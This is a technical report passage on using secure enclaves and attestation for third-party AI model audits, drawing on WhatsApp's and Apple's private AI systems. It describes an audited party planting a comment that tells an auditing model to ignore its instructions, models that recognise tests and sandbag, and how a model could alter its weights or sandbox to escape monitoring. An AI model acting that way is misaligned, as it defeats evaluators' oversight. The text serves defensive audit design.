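Trask and colleagues get around this by checking what the hidden code can do. Any program consists of functions made of smaller functions, down to basic operations that are not secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. The owner blacks out the sensitive parts, and a tool, syft-restrict, confirms that they call only functions on an agreed list. The list excludes any function that opens a network connection or writes data somewhere from which it could later leave. An evaluator can then be confident that a blacked-out passage does arithmetic on the prompts without sending them anywhere. The arrangement of the operations, which is the developer's real secret, stays hidden.

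This method suits a model written entirely in open libraries such as PyTorch or JAX, because anyone can read the code of each permitted function. It fails when the hidden code calls proprietary functions, such as the GPU routines developers often write to make a model run faster. Outsiders can't read these functions, so adding one to the list would mean trusting the developer's account of what it does. The Gemini trials had this problem, and AVERI accepted code it couldn't inspect. A developer could rewrite the model with open functions just for the audit, but the rewritten version would probably be slower, and someone would have to check that it gave the same answers.

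An allow-list also protects the evaluator better than it protects the developer. Inference code has no reason to send the developer anything, so the list can ban sending without stopping the code from working. Scoring code, however, produces a result that leaves the enclave by design. Hidden scoring code could use only permitted arithmetic to compute a "score" whose digits come from the weights. Trask and colleagues say the list for the evaluator's code should exclude functions that leak the developer's property, but it is hard to see how any list could do that when addition and multiplication are enough to leak the weights.

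### Sandboxes and open servers

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so it can confine code that nobody has read. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox and releases a single aggregate result. The auditor and the regulator agree on the code, and the developer never sees it. This arrangement would suit a compulsory audit, because a hostile developer couldn't delay the tests by objecting to the code.

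The developer then depends heavily on the sandbox. Schnabl and colleagues use it to protect integrity, so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the enclave's own logic or its earlier measurements. To protect secrets as well, the sandbox would have to block every output channel except the one for the result. The result would also need a fixed format, because even a single number could leak secrets if it were allowed a million digits.

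Schnabl and colleagues add that the model needs no sandbox if its code is public. The code can then be part of the software that everyone checks, and only the weights stay secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate scheme despite the similar name, includes a case like this, in which proprietary weights run on an open-source server. This is probably the neatest way to deal with secret inference code for any model that will run on such a server. However, *Attestable Audit* lets the verdict take any format, so the parties would still have to agree on how to limit it.

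### An AI auditor inside the enclave

Some audit questions are hard to turn into a script, such as whether a developer's code contains a backdoor. Answering that normally takes an expert who can read the code. Several proposals instead put a language model in the enclave to read it, an arrangement sometimes called an "auditor in a box". The model has access to the secrets but releases only findings of an agreed kind.

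The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a version in which the model inspects a company's private code and releases a score that reflects known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle do the same, but according to the survey, such properties are too open-ended to encode easily in a proof.

The two sides still have to agree on what the model may be asked. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a signed plan for a related problem, in which an AI company monitors its users' chats and the users want to limit what the company looks for. An open-source model carries out the plan inside the enclave. It never evaluates a question outside the plan, and both sides must sign again to change the plan. Using an open model matters because a model that only one side could examine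 might have been secretly trained to pass information through its answers.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) restricts the auditor to a limited number of true-or-false answers. Its current version calls AI services outside the enclave, and whoever runs those services might be able to read what the auditor sends them. It could switch to models running in confidential mode once the big developers offer them.

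The party under audit can also try to manipulate the auditing model, for example by hiding a comment in its code that tells the model to ignore its instructions and answer "true". The signed transcript would record the attempt, but that helps only if someone trustworthy can read it. If the auditing model is open, the party can also practise on an identical copy until the trick works. Running several different models and releasing only the majority's answer would make manipulation harder.

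Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem. In one test in *Agentic Witnessing*, Google's Gemini CLI tool looked for build outputs or logs showing that a project's code worked and found none, although an earlier summary had claimed otherwise. When the material is secret, outsiders can't inspect it to settle such a disagreement. A developer who gets a wrong verdict therefore needs a way to appeal, perhaps by putting more evidence into the enclave and having the auditor answer another agreed question. The enclave should log failed appeals, because otherwise a guilty developer could keep adjusting the evidence until it passed.

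### How much a result can carry

Even an agreed result leaks a little information. If the program can return one of N possible results, the result reveals at most log₂ N bits, however the program chooses it.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, come to 8 trillion bits. A list of 1,000 pass/fail results carries at most 1,000 bits. A scoring program written to steal the weights would need 8 billion such lists to export them all, which would take about 250 years at one list per second.

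**Prompts** are far smaller. In a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each come to about 1.7 million bits. If the developer received the pass/fail results, its inference code could leak the prompts by making the model fail chosen ones. Each list of 1,000 results could carry 1,000 bits, so 1,700 lists would be enough to reveal every prompt. Fewer would probably be needed, since ordinary text compresses well.

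An architectural secret can fit in a few bits. McCann-Sayles and Verma list the size of the weights, and even the size of the serving code, among the things a developer may want to hide. Suppose a model could have anywhere from 1 billion to 10 trillion parameters, and a competitor wants to know the number to within about 10%. That range contains about 97 steps of 10%, so 7 bits are enough to identify the right one, and a single score out of 1,000 can carry almost 10 bits.

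Limiting the output therefore protects the weights very well and the prompts fairly well, but it does almost nothing to protect a small fact about the architecture, such as the number of layers. To protect that, the developer has to control what the scoring code can access. If the code runs in its own compartment and receives only the text of the answers, it can't read the number of layers and so can't report it.

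The table applies the same calculation to richer outputs, assuming answers of 500 tokens and a layer of 10,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One score out of 1,000 | 10 bits | Practically none |
| 1,000 pass/fail results | 1,000 bits | One part in 8 billion |
| 1,000 written answers | 8.5 million bits | About one part in a million |
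| One layer's activations for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens | 16 billion bits | 0.2% |
| The same for 100 layers | 1.6 trillion bits | 20% |

Written answers are too small to contain the weights, but they could hold all the prompts five times over. They should go only to the evaluator, who already knows the prompts. The answers could also contain the developer's source code, since 8.5 million bits is about a megabyte, enough for roughly 25,000 lines. The developer can't check them for stolen code without seeing material that may reveal the prompts, which is another reason to give the scoring code access only to text. The answers reveal little new about a model already on sale, since any customer can collect more of them through the API. Answers from a helpful-only version, or the model's hidden reasoning, would reveal more.

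Activations are best kept inside the enclave. An evaluator who wants to detect lies can train the detector there and take away only its accuracy. The trained detector could itself reveal the layer's width, because a simple detector has one weight for every unit in the layer. Raw token scores can also reveal the width of the last hidden layer. In a standard language model, they are a linear function of that layer, so someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out its width from the number of linearly independent sets.

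Repeated queries reveal more than any single query does. If an evaluator gets a score for 1,000 prompts and then for the same list minus one prompt, the difference shows how the model did on that prompt. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among more than a million. The limit on what may leave the enclave should therefore apply to the whole audit rather than to each run.

A result's timing also carries information. If a run can end at any second within an hour, its finishing time can carry almost 12 bits, more than the score does. The enclave should release results at a fixed time and report failures using a short list of standard codes. The program's memory-access patterns may also reveal information to the host, and limits on output don't prevent this.

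A short open-source program at the exit can enforce most of these rules, for example by accepting a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and rejecting anything else. That program is much easier to read than all the code behind it, but it has to run where the hidden code can't alter it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a controlled exit that would do a similar job for signals from inside the model. According to that paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready, but the interface for extracting those signals still has to be built and tested.

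### What a score leaves out

The strictest rule is to release only the final result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would guarantee to both sides that nothing else is released. This rule protects secrets best, but it can leave the evaluator with a number that nobody can interpret.

Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 hacking tasks. It may have lacked the skill for the other 600, but it may also have refused some, run out of time or failed because of a fault in the test. An evaluator who sees only the total can't tell these causes apart, and they have very different implications for safety.

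The model may also have changed its behavior because it recognized the test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes frontier models that can very reliably tell tests from real use, some of which reason about how to respond strategically. A model that reasons this way might underperform on a test of dangerous skills or act more cooperative than it is. Its written reasoning sometimes reveals this, but an evaluator who receives only a score can't see that reasoning.

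Transcripts may not be enough either. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. An audit could run a detector for this unstated recognition inside the enclave and release only how often it fires.

An auditor inside the enclave could recover some of the lost detail by reading every transcript and sorting the attempts into five groups: solved, refused, out of time, spoiled by a faulty test, and apparently held back. The five totals for 1,000 tasks carry only about 35 bits, little more than the score alone. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, so the auditor would put an unexpected kind of failure in the wrong group.

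For that reason, a human evaluator should read at least some of the transcripts, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini trial. If the developer won't release them all, the enclave could release 20 chosen at random. At 500 tokens each, they would carry at most 170,000 bits. The evaluator has to negotiate access to the transcripts before the audit starts, because the enclave deletes them when it shuts down.

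## Checking that the agreed code is what runs

Even if the evaluator and the developer agree on every line of a program, whoever starts the machine could load a different one. Attestation lets both sides check which program was loaded before they send anything. Most failures come from which files the chip hashes, when it hashes them, and how carefully each side checks the signed report.

### From power-on to the release of secrets

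Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) is a technical guide to the enclaves where WhatsApp's owner runs AI features on users' private messages. It covers the whole sequence for AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. An audit on similar machines would follow much the same steps, with the evaluator in the place of the user's phone:

1. At launch, AMD's security processor hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's command line and a small set of start-up files. The result is the launch measurement.
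2. The start-up files contain the expected hash of the main file system, and the machine continues only if the actual hash agrees. The main file system contains the programs that check whatever loads later.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report against NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they differ.
4. The evaluator connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
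5. The enclave makes a fresh key pair. The private key never leaves its memory.
6. The chip signs a report. The report contains the launch measurement, the firmware version, the security settings, and hashes that cover the public key, the nonce and the list of software loaded later.
7. The evaluator checks that the certificates lead from the signature back to AMD's root key, that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off and that every measurement has the agreed value.
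8. The evaluator encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read them. The developer makes the same checks with its own nonce before sending the weights.

The report has to include the enclave's public key because the host carries the messages. Otherwise, the host could send its own public key alongside a genuine report and read everything the evaluator sent. The nonce stops the host from reusing an old report.

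Many systems keep the measurement in a register that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only update it by one rule:

new value = hash(old value, hash of next component)

Suppose, as a toy example, that the register starts at 0, and that the hash function multiplies the old value by 7, adds the hash of the next component and keeps the last two digits. The machine loads firmware with hash 12, an operating system with hash 45 and an audit program with hash 78. Then someone alters one file in the operating system, which changes the operating system's hash to 46.

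| Component loaded | Register, original files | Register, one altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Operating system | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, so 30 |
| Audit program | 7 × 29 + 78 = 281, so 81 | 7 × 30 + 78 = 288, so 88 |

The evaluator expects 81 but sees 88, so sends nothing. Loading the audit program before the operating system would also change the result, to 79. An attacker who altered the operating system could easily cheat this toy hash by using an audit program whose hash is 71, which would bring the result back to 81. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of files with the same result.

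Meta's machines get the same effect by storing the expected hash of each layer in the layer before it. Anyone who alters the main file system must also alter the start-up files, which changes the launch measurement.

### From the hash back to the source code

A matching hash shows that the machine loaded a particular set of files, but not what those files do. Suppose the developer publishes its source code and says the compiled program's hash is 81. The evaluator reads the code, finds nothing wrong, and receives a report containing 81. If the evaluator can't build a program with that hash from the source, it has to trust the developer's claim that the program came from that code.

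*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone could exploit this. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to write it after examining the system before launch. In its scenario, a Meta engineer replaces the program that starts the virtual machine with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of certain hashes instead of all 32. The engineer includes this change in a legitimate update, so Meta approves and publishes the new measurement. The engineer then creates a malicious start-up file whose hash matches the real file's hash in those 4 bytes, which takes about 4 billion tries and is easy for a computer. The machine now runs the engineer's code and still produces an approved report.

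A reproducible build would expose the swap, because anyone who compiled the published source would get a different measurement. Trask and colleagues point out that only one honest person needs to rebuild the software and publish the mismatch.

Making a build reproducible is hard. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists timestamps, file order, folder names and uninitialized memory among the things that can make two builds of the same source differ. Debian, a version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Digital signatures are especially hard to reproduce, because many need a secret key and a random number that outsiders must not have. Google's enclave operating system has a problem of this kind, so outsiders could not reproduce the builds in the Gemini trials.

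Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling the program inside an enclave so that the chip can certify the build. A fresh enclave starts from a public image and opens a sandbox, which downloads the source code. Before any of that code runs, a small program outside the sandbox records the hash of the source, and it accepts only one hash. The build then runs in the sandbox, where even malicious build instructions can't change the record. Afterwards, the chip signs a statement that ties together the builder's image, the source and the finished program. Anyone can check the statement almost instantly, without rebuilding the program.

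In their tests, this added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. It compiled Clang, a large, complicated compiler, without changes to Clang's source or build scripts.

This could suit audits well because the source code can stay private. A developer could show its inference code to one reviewer whom both sides trust, and the signed statement would then prove to the evaluator that the program in the audit enclave was built from the code the reviewer read. This also works when there are signing steps, since nobody has to repeat the build.

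An evaluator who relies on a build run in an enclave has to trust the chip's maker, whereas anyone can repeat a reproducible build on any machine. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several chip makers. If the results are identical, the evaluator needs only one of those makers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which. Neither method helps if the source code contains a backdoor that reviewers miss.

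### What a public log adds

The WhatsApp app connects only to software whose hash is in a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. Meta could still run malicious software, but it would first have to log its hash, and researchers could then ask for the software and examine it. Apple keeps a public log for its own private AI system for the same reason.

A log adds little to a single audit between two parties, because both already know which hash they expect. It becomes useful when other people have to rely on the result, or when evaluators want to reuse a program that someone else has reviewed. It also gives everyone one place to learn that a version has turned out to be unsafe. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list is valid for only 24 hours.

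When Hess and colleagues examined the system, the app didn't check which log an entry came from, so an insider could have registered malicious software in a test log that nobody watched. The app also accepted old entries indefinitely, so an insider could have brought back a version with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems.

The log itself still had a weakness. Cloudflare signs each entry separately, so it could show two researchers different histories, and they would have to compare every entry to notice. Hess and colleagues recommended applying the register rule here too, by including in each new entry a hash of the one before. Two people who agreed on the latest hash would then agree on the whole history. The October 2026 edition of Meta's guide still describes a simple log without this protection. Meta argues that cheating would require two companies to collude. That is a reasonable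 defence for a messaging app, but it would be less so if the log's keeper were also a party to the audit.

### Checking for oneself or using a service

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the internet standards body IETF, separates the "verifier", who examines the report, from the "relying party", who decides whether to trust the machine. An evaluator can do both jobs or use a service as the verifier.

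In the passport model, the enclave sends its report to a verification service, receives a signed verdict and shows that verdict to the evaluator. In the background-check model, the enclave sends the report to the evaluator, who passes it to the service. Evaluators should prefer the background-check model because it gives them the original report, which they can examine again or take elsewhere for a second opinion.

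| Who verifies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Nobody else's verdict to trust | It must keep certificates, lists of revoked keys and minimum firmware versions up to date |
| The chip maker's service | The evaluator already has to trust this company | An outage can stop the audit |
| The cloud company's service | Convenient, and built for that cloud's machines | The host may be vouching for its own machine |

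A service can confirm that a genuine chip with recent firmware signed the report, but no service can determine on its own which program the evaluator and developer agreed on. The evaluator must either give the service the expected measurements or check the report's measurements against them itself.

Evaluators who run the check themselves still depend on the chip makers. Gu and colleagues traced what happens when software in a confidential virtual machine checks an H100. The software follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads NVIDIA's reference values and compares them with the 64 measurements in the GPU's report. The firmware is closed, so an evaluator can't derive those values independently. The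 same is true of the processor's lowest layers. Trask and colleagues accept this partly because that firmware is the same for every customer, so a host can't use a special version against one evaluator.

When an audit involves valuable secrets, the evaluator should probably run the check itself and use the chip maker's service as a second opinion. An evaluator without the staff for this could pay an independent specialist. Evaluators should avoid the arrangement used in the Gemini trials, where the check relied on a service run by the company being tested.

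### What Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system

The best public evidence on how these checks fail comes from the Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's system for summarizing messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a language model has to process the decrypted text to summarize it. Meta runs the model in AMD and NVIDIA enclaves that its own engineers are not supposed to be able to open. This is close to the situation in an enclave audit.

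Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025. They had access to source code and working machines, and considered what a malicious Meta engineer could do. Hess and colleagues report 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data in normal operation. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a separate assessment, begun about the same time, of the summary service. Together, the two audits listed 49 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

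Two of the worst problems involved data that the chip never measured. The host supplied each virtual machine with a disk of settings, and one Linux setting can name a file of code to load before a program starts. An insider could have disguised malicious code as an ordinary data file, put it on the disk and pointed the setting at it. The code would have run with full privileges while the machine kept producing valid reports. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and restricts the length and characters of their values.

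The host also supplied the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, and these tables can contain small programs. The consultants wrote one that defined a fake device. When the virtual machine started, the device wrote a marker at a memory address they had chosen, and the launch measurement did not change. Meta has since added the expected hash of the tables to the launch measurement, and the machine now checks the real tables against that hash.

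Another problem was that WhatsApp's app read the firmware version only from the attestation report, where compromised firmware can put any number. An attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could have passed it off as new. AMD chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version, and AMD's certificate for the key includes that version. Trask and colleagues write that a machine cannot misreport its firmware because the version is bound to the signing key, but this is true only if the verifier checks the certificate, which WhatsApp's app now does.

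The reports also contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and private key, then used them to impersonate a genuine enclave. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the attacker could keep doing this without access to any enclave. Meta now puts a random number from each connection into the report. Designers of audit systems could easily make the same mistake, since Schnabl and colleagues omit replay prevention from their protocols for brevity, although they note that real systems need it.

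Meta's virtual machines switched on the GPU's confidential mode but did not verify the GPU's identity. An insider could have attached a device that imitated a protected GPU, logged the data and passed the work to an ordinary one. The virtual machine now checks the GPU before the main program starts.

If an evaluator collected the processor's report and the GPU's report separately, the host could send genuine reports from two different machines. It is safer for measured software inside the virtual machine to check the GPU over its own connection. The evaluator can then confirm from the launch measurement that the software includes this check.

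A less serious finding involved the program that checked the model weights and system prompts against the log. The main program could start even if this check failed, so Meta made the main program depend on it. The same mistake would be much worse in an audit if the evaluator's own software began sending prompts before it had finished verifying the report.

By August 2025, Meta had fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Two of the four partly resolved issues were high severity. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the software, and the app still couldn't verify that a report came from one of Meta's own machines, which matters because an attacker with a stolen chip key can forge reports.

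Trail of Bits concluded that these were mistakes in building and deploying the system, not flaws in the idea of enclaves, and expects other projects to repeat them. That seems likely, because Meta had far more money and staff for this than most evaluators will have, and an enclave built for a single audit will probably get less scrutiny than a service for millions of people.

Trail of Bits also thinks that many of the issues would have come to light if someone had tested what happens when a component misbehaves. An evaluator can do this with dummy prompts before the real audit:

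| Failure | Test with dummy data | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured settings | Change one setting and restart | The machine starts normally with the same measurement |
| False firmware version | Give the verifier a report and a certificate with different versions | The verifier accepts them |
| Replayed report | Answer a new nonce with yesterday's report | The verifier accepts it |
| Secrets released too early | Start a machine with the wrong program | Dummy prompts arrive anyway |
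| Unchecked GPU | Turn off the GPU's confidential mode | The audit program starts |
| GPU report from another machine | Substitute a genuine report from a second server | The verifier accepts the pair |
| Software changed after launch | Alter a program while the machine is running | A new report shows the old measurement |

Many enclaves will fail the last test even if their designers have made no mistake.

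### What happens after launch

Hugenroth and colleagues write that with current enclaves, the guarantees of attestation "stop at boot time". The chip measures the software as it starts, but not afterwards. A nonce proves that the chip signed the report a moment ago, but the measurement in the report may be from last week.

Software can change after launch if someone leaves a way in, such as remote login, or if a program breaks out of its sandbox. Hess and colleagues warned about the second possibility when Meta was planning to put its applications in containers, a kind of sandbox, inside the virtual machine. An application that escaped could interfere with the software that prepares the reports and give a false hash for its own container. Meta now loads each container only once, at start-up, and must restart the virtual machine to change it. This stops the host from quietly replacing a container,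 but an application could still escape.

In an audit, the most important data usually arrive after the enclave launches. Google, for example, streamed Gemini's weights into a running enclave, so the launch measurement could not identify the model. To identify it, Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave hash the weights after decrypting them. The chip then signs a second statement that ties this hash to the audit code, the test data and the result.

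That hash must cover the names of the files as well as their contents. Meta hashed the contents in alphabetical order of filename but did not hash the names themselves. Hess and colleagues showed that an insider could add a file that nobody would examine closely, then rename the files so that the enclave loaded it as part of the model. Meta did not fix this, partly because such files can no longer contain code that runs. That reason is weaker for an audit, because loading the wrong weights would mean testing the wrong model.

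Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help contain very capable models during tests of their hacking skills. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or the software running the test, the hash would no longer match and the machine "would immediately come to a halt".

Launch measurements alone would not reveal a change made to the weights, sandbox or test software after launch. The measurement doesn't include the weights, so changing them can't affect it. It may include the sandbox and test software, but the chip hashes them only once, as they load, so a later change in memory doesn't alter the recorded value. Even a mismatch would not stop the machine by itself, because the chip only signs reports. The evaluator compares the values, usually once and before sending any prompts.

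The suggestion is right in one case, where the model alters a measured file on disk and the machine then restarts. The next launch would produce a different measurement, and a careful evaluator would send the machine nothing. But a model would not need a restart to cheat on a test or escape from it.

Developers could get closer to what Trask and colleagues have in mind by adding a monitor outside the model's sandbox. It could rehash the weights and test software every few minutes and shut the machine down if anything had changed. The launch measurement would include the monitor, so the evaluator would know it was there at the start. The monitor could miss a change that the model made and reversed between two checks. A model that took over the whole virtual machine could also switch the monitor off and then request genuine reports that still showed the approved measurement.

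The monitor would therefore need protection from the operating system it watches. Hugenroth and colleagues argue for nested enclaves, one inside another, but current hardware doesn't offer them. AMD's processors do allow a small supervisor with more privileges than the operating system to run inside a confidential virtual machine. Hess and colleagues recommend using one to measure the hardware tables. A monitor might be able to run there too, although it would probably have trouble reading weights in the GPU's memory.

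A simpler precaution is to hash the weights and the test software again at the end of the audit, using a program the model can't access. If the hash is different, something has changed and the results are unreliable. A matching hash is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the model could have restored the original files before the check.

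## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders check it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which started in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's phone or computer. Before sending anything to Apple's servers, the device automatically checks the enclave, so no specialist has to read signed reports by hand. Apple promises that nobody but the user can read a request, not even its own staff, and it publishes enough of the system for outsiders to test that promise.

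In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that a Mac proofread text locally but used PCC to summarize an email. The Mac didn't show the user which was happening and had no setting to keep everything local, so people can depend on PCC's guarantees without knowing they are using it.

### Five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, sets out what it has to do.

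- **Stateless computation.** A server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. As a backstop, the server picks a new disk encryption key at every restart and never stores it, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that this can hold only if Apple doesn't train models on the data.
- **Enforceable guarantees.** Technology has to impose the limits, because company policy can fail. For example, the load balancers that direct traffic never have the keys to decrypt it, so an engineer who is fixing one can't log users' prompts by accident.
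- **No privileged runtime access.** Engineers usually keep a way to log in to a failing server. Apple left that out, along with debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Only measurements and log entries that Apple specified in advance can leave the server.
- **Non-targetability.** Someone who breaks into one server must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. Reaching that person should require an attack on the whole system, which Apple is more likely to notice.
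- **Verifiable transparency.** Researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

### Following one request

1. The device identifies itself to Apple and gets a long-lived token, which shows that it may use the service but not whose it is.
2. It exchanges this for a batch of single-use tokens through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the device's internet address from Apple.
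3. The load balancer offers the device a few servers that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't pick special servers for a special person.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the software's measurement in Apple's public log.
5. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
6. The request travels through the relay with a single-use token attached. Apple's gateway checks the token.
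7. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, sends back the answer and deletes the data.

Apple uses blind signatures, so it can issue a token to a known customer without being able to recognize that token later. In a toy version with small numbers (real keys are hundreds of digits long), Apple's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and the device wants a signature on the number 5. The device picks a random number, 2, and computes 5 × 2³ = 40. It sends Apple 7, the remainder after dividing 40 by 33. Apple signs this by computing 7⁷ and returns the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 28. The device divides 28 by its random number to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Apple saw 7 and 28 when it knew who was asking, but it sees 5 and 14 when the device spends the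 token, and it can't connect the two pairs without the random number.

These steps limit what an attacker gains from one compromised server. If Apple had 10,000 servers and each device encrypted its request to 10 of them, one server could decrypt about 0.1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose which users' requests those were.

Apple also tries to prevent tampering with the servers. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine, then inspects the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. An independent auditor reports every quarter on how Apple sets up and protects the servers, but gives no opinion on the AI services that run on them.

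### What researchers receive

Apple publishes the compiled software for every production release, and anyone can compare it with the measurements in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the other resources, which have been public since October 2024. They include a detailed security guide and the source code for some key parts, such as the program that checks attestations and the one that filters logs. Anyone with a suitable Mac can also use a virtual research environment to start a release, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify the software to test how it fails.

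Apple pays people who find serious security flaws. Its maximum rewards range from $50,000 for data exposed by a configuration mistake to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code with any privileges the attacker chooses.

Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, or less if an update comes out sooner. Until then, a phone can trust a release that no outsider has been able to inspect. The log still discourages cheating, because Apple will eventually have to publish software that matches the log entry. That deterrent is reasonable for a permanent service, but an audit could end before anyone had inspected the software.

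### What outsiders have found

The more serious of the published flaws was in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this program runs with full privileges, downloads parts of the system as archives and unpacks them into a temporary folder. A file whose name begins with "../" lands one folder higher. The program didn't check for such names, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the server before the server's normal protections were running. Sentry's researcher used Apple's virtual environment to show that an attacker could redirect the server's telemetry, including data about inference, to an outside machine.

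Two safeguards could have prevented this. The function that should have validated the configuration was empty in Apple's published source code, and the hash of each archive was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave the hash out. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* reports that Apple has since fixed the flaw and that attestation didn't cover the configuration files involved. WhatsApp's system had much the same weakness in its unmeasured settings. The attack required control of a server's configuration. PCC's users may be willing to trust Apple with that control, but an evaluator would be less willing to trust a developer who hosted the machine.

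Dittmar and colleagues tested the tokens and found several differences between Apple's description and its servers' behavior:

- A single-use token worked between two and five times.
- Apple's documentation says that the server checks whether a single-use token came from the long-lived token sent with it. In the tests, tokens from two different devices worked together.
- The published source code checks the signature on the long-lived token. The servers accepted the token even after the researchers had replaced its signature with zeros.
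- Each single-use token comes with a value that links it to the long-lived one. A server that receives all three could tell which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it was.

None of this let the researchers read another person's prompts, and the first three mostly weaken Apple's defences against overuse. Dittmar and colleagues reported everything to Apple, which clarified its documentation but did not change the system.

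The missing signature check is the most instructive for an audit, because someone who had read only the source code would have believed that the check was running. A setting may have turned the check off, but outsiders can't easily tell, because Apple's builds aren't reproducible. Researchers have to study the compiled program, and Apple has removed the labels that would make it easier to follow.

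### The move to Google's machines

Until 2026, Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers for Private Cloud Compute. That June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the most demanding work would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google custom-built the models with technology behind Gemini. Apple's own servers remain in use.

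Apple kept all five requirements, but it decided that an ordinary confidential virtual machine wasn't enough to meet them. It added several protections:

- **Checks on the host.** Apple doesn't rely on the enclave alone to keep out a malicious host, partly because of side channels, and treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple built an open-source version of that software so that outsiders could inspect it.
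- **Two sources of trust.** If a compromised component could leak users' data, its software attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent companies. A key stolen from one of them should not be enough to fake a report.
- **A list of machines.** Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service.
- **A separate place for keys.** The keys stay in their own confidential virtual machine, which receives no input from outside.

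flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple repeated its old promise after removing the part that supported it. The Google machines lack Apple's Secure Enclave, the security processor that guards the keys on Apple's own servers, and outsiders still can't reproduce the software. The first objection seems too strong. Users now depend on more companies, but no longer on one company for everything, and a fake report would have to get past two of them. The objection about reproducibility is right, and it applied just as much to the original system.

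Outsiders also had less to inspect at first. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer and release an updated security guide later in the year. In August, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a contents list for the guide that had no chapter on Google Cloud. The list did include a new agent that can keep "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation, so some parts of PCC now retain limited information between requests.

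### Similar services

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can check | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips, and Intel and NVIDIA chips on Google Cloud | All compiled releases, some source code and a test environment | Nobody outside can reproduce the builds |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's TPUs | Mainly the findings of outside auditors | Google makes the chips and runs the servers |
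| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA chips | Measurements in a log kept by Cloudflare, and software on request | Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds when Trail of Bits checked |

Google describes a system much like Apple's, with verified software and no way for administrators to get into the running programs, but still lists deeper outside verification as a future step. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system but noted that its review had only limited coverage of some parts, including the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced that the service would also store users' data between sessions, which is useful in an assistant but would be undesirable in an audit.

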